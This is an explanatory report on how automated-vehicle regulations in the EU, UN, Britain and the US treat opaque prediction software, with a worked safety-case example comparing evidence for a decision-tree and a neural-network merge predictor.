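A log is useful only if the system produces forecasts to record, which an end-to-end driving model may not do. Forecasts take little storage. Recording five manoeuvre probabilities for each of 50 vehicles, at four bytes per number and ten forecasts a second, takes 10,000 bytes a second, or 36 megabytes an hour. A buyer should require these forecasts to be logged, together with the object list, the chosen plan, the software version and enough sensor data to replay the scene.

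### What approval requires

European Union Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for type approval of fully automated vehicles. Under type approval, an authority approves a design before the manufacturer sells it. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) identifies three ways the regulation deals with software that nobody can fully inspect. It limits where and when the system may drive, it tests the behaviour of the whole system in set scenarios without examining the mechanisms of specific components, and it relies on road testing and monitoring after sale.

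A manufacturer therefore gains no advantage in approval by using a readable predictor instead of a black box. Besides driving tests, approval requires the manufacturer to document its safety concept and submit to an audit of its safety management. But the documentation can describe a predictor's purpose, limits and backup without explaining how it makes forecasts. The vehicle must also record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres, but it need not record its forecasts of what other drivers will do.

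Eriksson builds on the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity in algorithms: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning does not work in steps that match human reasoning. Eriksson adds a fourth, behaviour that emerges only when a system interacts with an open environment. A readable predictor can reduce the third kind of opacity but does little about the fourth. That limit matters for the school-bus failures, which arose from the combination of a forecast, a courtesy feature and a stopped bus.

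Eriksson concludes that approval under the European rule leaves the uncertainty unresolved, and that the technology and the rules are continually adjusted after deployment, with the public as subjects of a continuing experiment. This also describes the American cases, although the regulator there doesn't approve the design first. The objection isn't decisive, because no test programme could include every unusual situation, such as a badly towed pickup. But safety then depends heavily on how well someone monitors the cars after deployment, and Europe may be weak on this. Avenoso (2026), in *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, argues that monitoring there has not kept pace with new driver-assistance systems. Cars with those systems still have a driver, and the same gap would matter more in cars without one.

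EU type approval also doesn't determine where such a car may drive. *Autonomous vehicles*, an overview by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes rules that differ between countries, with Italy, for example, concentrating on regulated road tests.

The United Nations sets vehicle rules that many countries adopt, including EU members, Britain and Japan. Its Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on motorways and includes a requirement close to the slip-road scene. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at that moment is more than

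closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

with the closing speed in metres per second. At 8 metres per second this comes to 1.02 seconds, or a gap of about 8 metres. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. It applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. A car can therefore meet the requirement by recognising a merge that has already begun, without anticipating anything.

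A wider UN regulation for automated driving systems relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring in service. It does not require an interpretable model either. The UN's vehicle forum was due to vote on it in June 2026, and on that timetable it could not take effect before early 2027.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and lets the government demand information from companies. Much of the detail depends on later regulations, and the government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Under its code of practice for trials, the government already asks companies for a safety case.

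The United States has no federal approval test for how well an automated car drives. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that mostly cover equipment and crash protection. Federal oversight begins after something goes wrong, and NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. Cruise and Waymo both did so within days of the collisions in San Francisco and Santa Monica. States can also require their own permits.

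ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is a specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It isn't law, but a customer can require compliance in a contract. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, manage the training data, test the result, monitor the component in use and assemble an argument that it is safe enough. Explanation methods can support that argument, but the specification does not require an interpretable model.

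| Rule | Explanation of the model | Recorded data | Scenario tests | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU 2022/1426 | No | Yes | Yes | Documented and audited safety concept |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Yes | Yes | Documented and audited safety concept |
| Wider UN regulation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain, 2024 Act | Not in the Act | Yes, details to follow | Details to follow | For trials, under the code of practice |
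| US federal rules | No | Crash reports, and more on request | No | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Optional support | Training data and monitoring in use | Tests of the AI component | Yes, for the AI component |

The EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for high-risk systems, but it leaves vehicles mainly to type-approval law. Regulators do not require interpretable predictors, so a buyer who wants one will have to ask for it.

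### One claim, two kinds of evidence

A safety case breaks a broad statement, such as "the car is safe to use on this motorway", into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Suppose the planner starts to leave room when a merge becomes 20% likely. One of the claims might then be:

*When a vehicle on a slip road is going to merge in front of the ego vehicle, the predictor gives that merge a probability of at least 20% three seconds before the vehicle reaches the lane marking. It fails to do so in fewer than 1 in 1,000 merges.*

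The evidence would differ between a decision tree and a neural network (the numbers are invented):

| | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about the model | A solver proves that the probability is at least 20% whenever the target is ahead and its lane ends within 150 metres | The network gave at least 20% in all of 3,000 recorded merges |
| Evidence about traffic | In all of 3,000 recorded merges, the car's sensors showed the target in that situation three seconds ahead | The same test covers this |
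| Main weaknesses | A mistake in the formula, or a later change to the priors | Reliance on the wrong vehicles, which may show up only in unusual traffic |
| After retraining | Repeat the proof | Repeat the test, in time with new recordings |

The figure is 3,000 because, if the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in that many independent merges would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result therefore supports the claim with roughly 95% confidence. A single failure would raise the upper limit to about 1.6 in 1,000, which is too high to support the claim. The merges also need to come from many places and days, because two failures can have the same cause, as happened with the towed pickup.

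Both suppliers need recordings, so the tree has an advantage only when the model changes. The tree supplier's recordings are evidence about traffic and sensors, not about the tree, so they remain valid after retraining, and the supplier only has to repeat the proof. The network's supplier can also rerun its old recordings quickly. But if its engineers keep choosing the version that does best on those 3,000 merges, they gradually fit the network to the test and will need new recordings. If the predictor changes every few weeks, using a tree could spare the supplier considerable recording work.

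Both arguments also need a second claim, about false alarms. A predictor that gave every vehicle on every slip road a 20% chance of merging in front would satisfy the first claim, but it would make the car keep slowing down unnecessarily.

A supplier can give the network a similar guarantee without making it readable. A short rule after the network could raise the probability to 20% whenever the target is ahead and its lane ends within 150 metres. The combined system then meets the same condition as the tree by design. For simple claims, this may sacrifice the least accuracy, since the network's predictions stay the same everywhere else. The drawback is that the rule can hide the fact that the network has stopped recognising merges. Motional's engineers found the same problem when a backup stopped their car for a cyclist. The supplier should therefore log every case in which the rule overrides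 the network, and report failure rates for both the network alone and the combined system.
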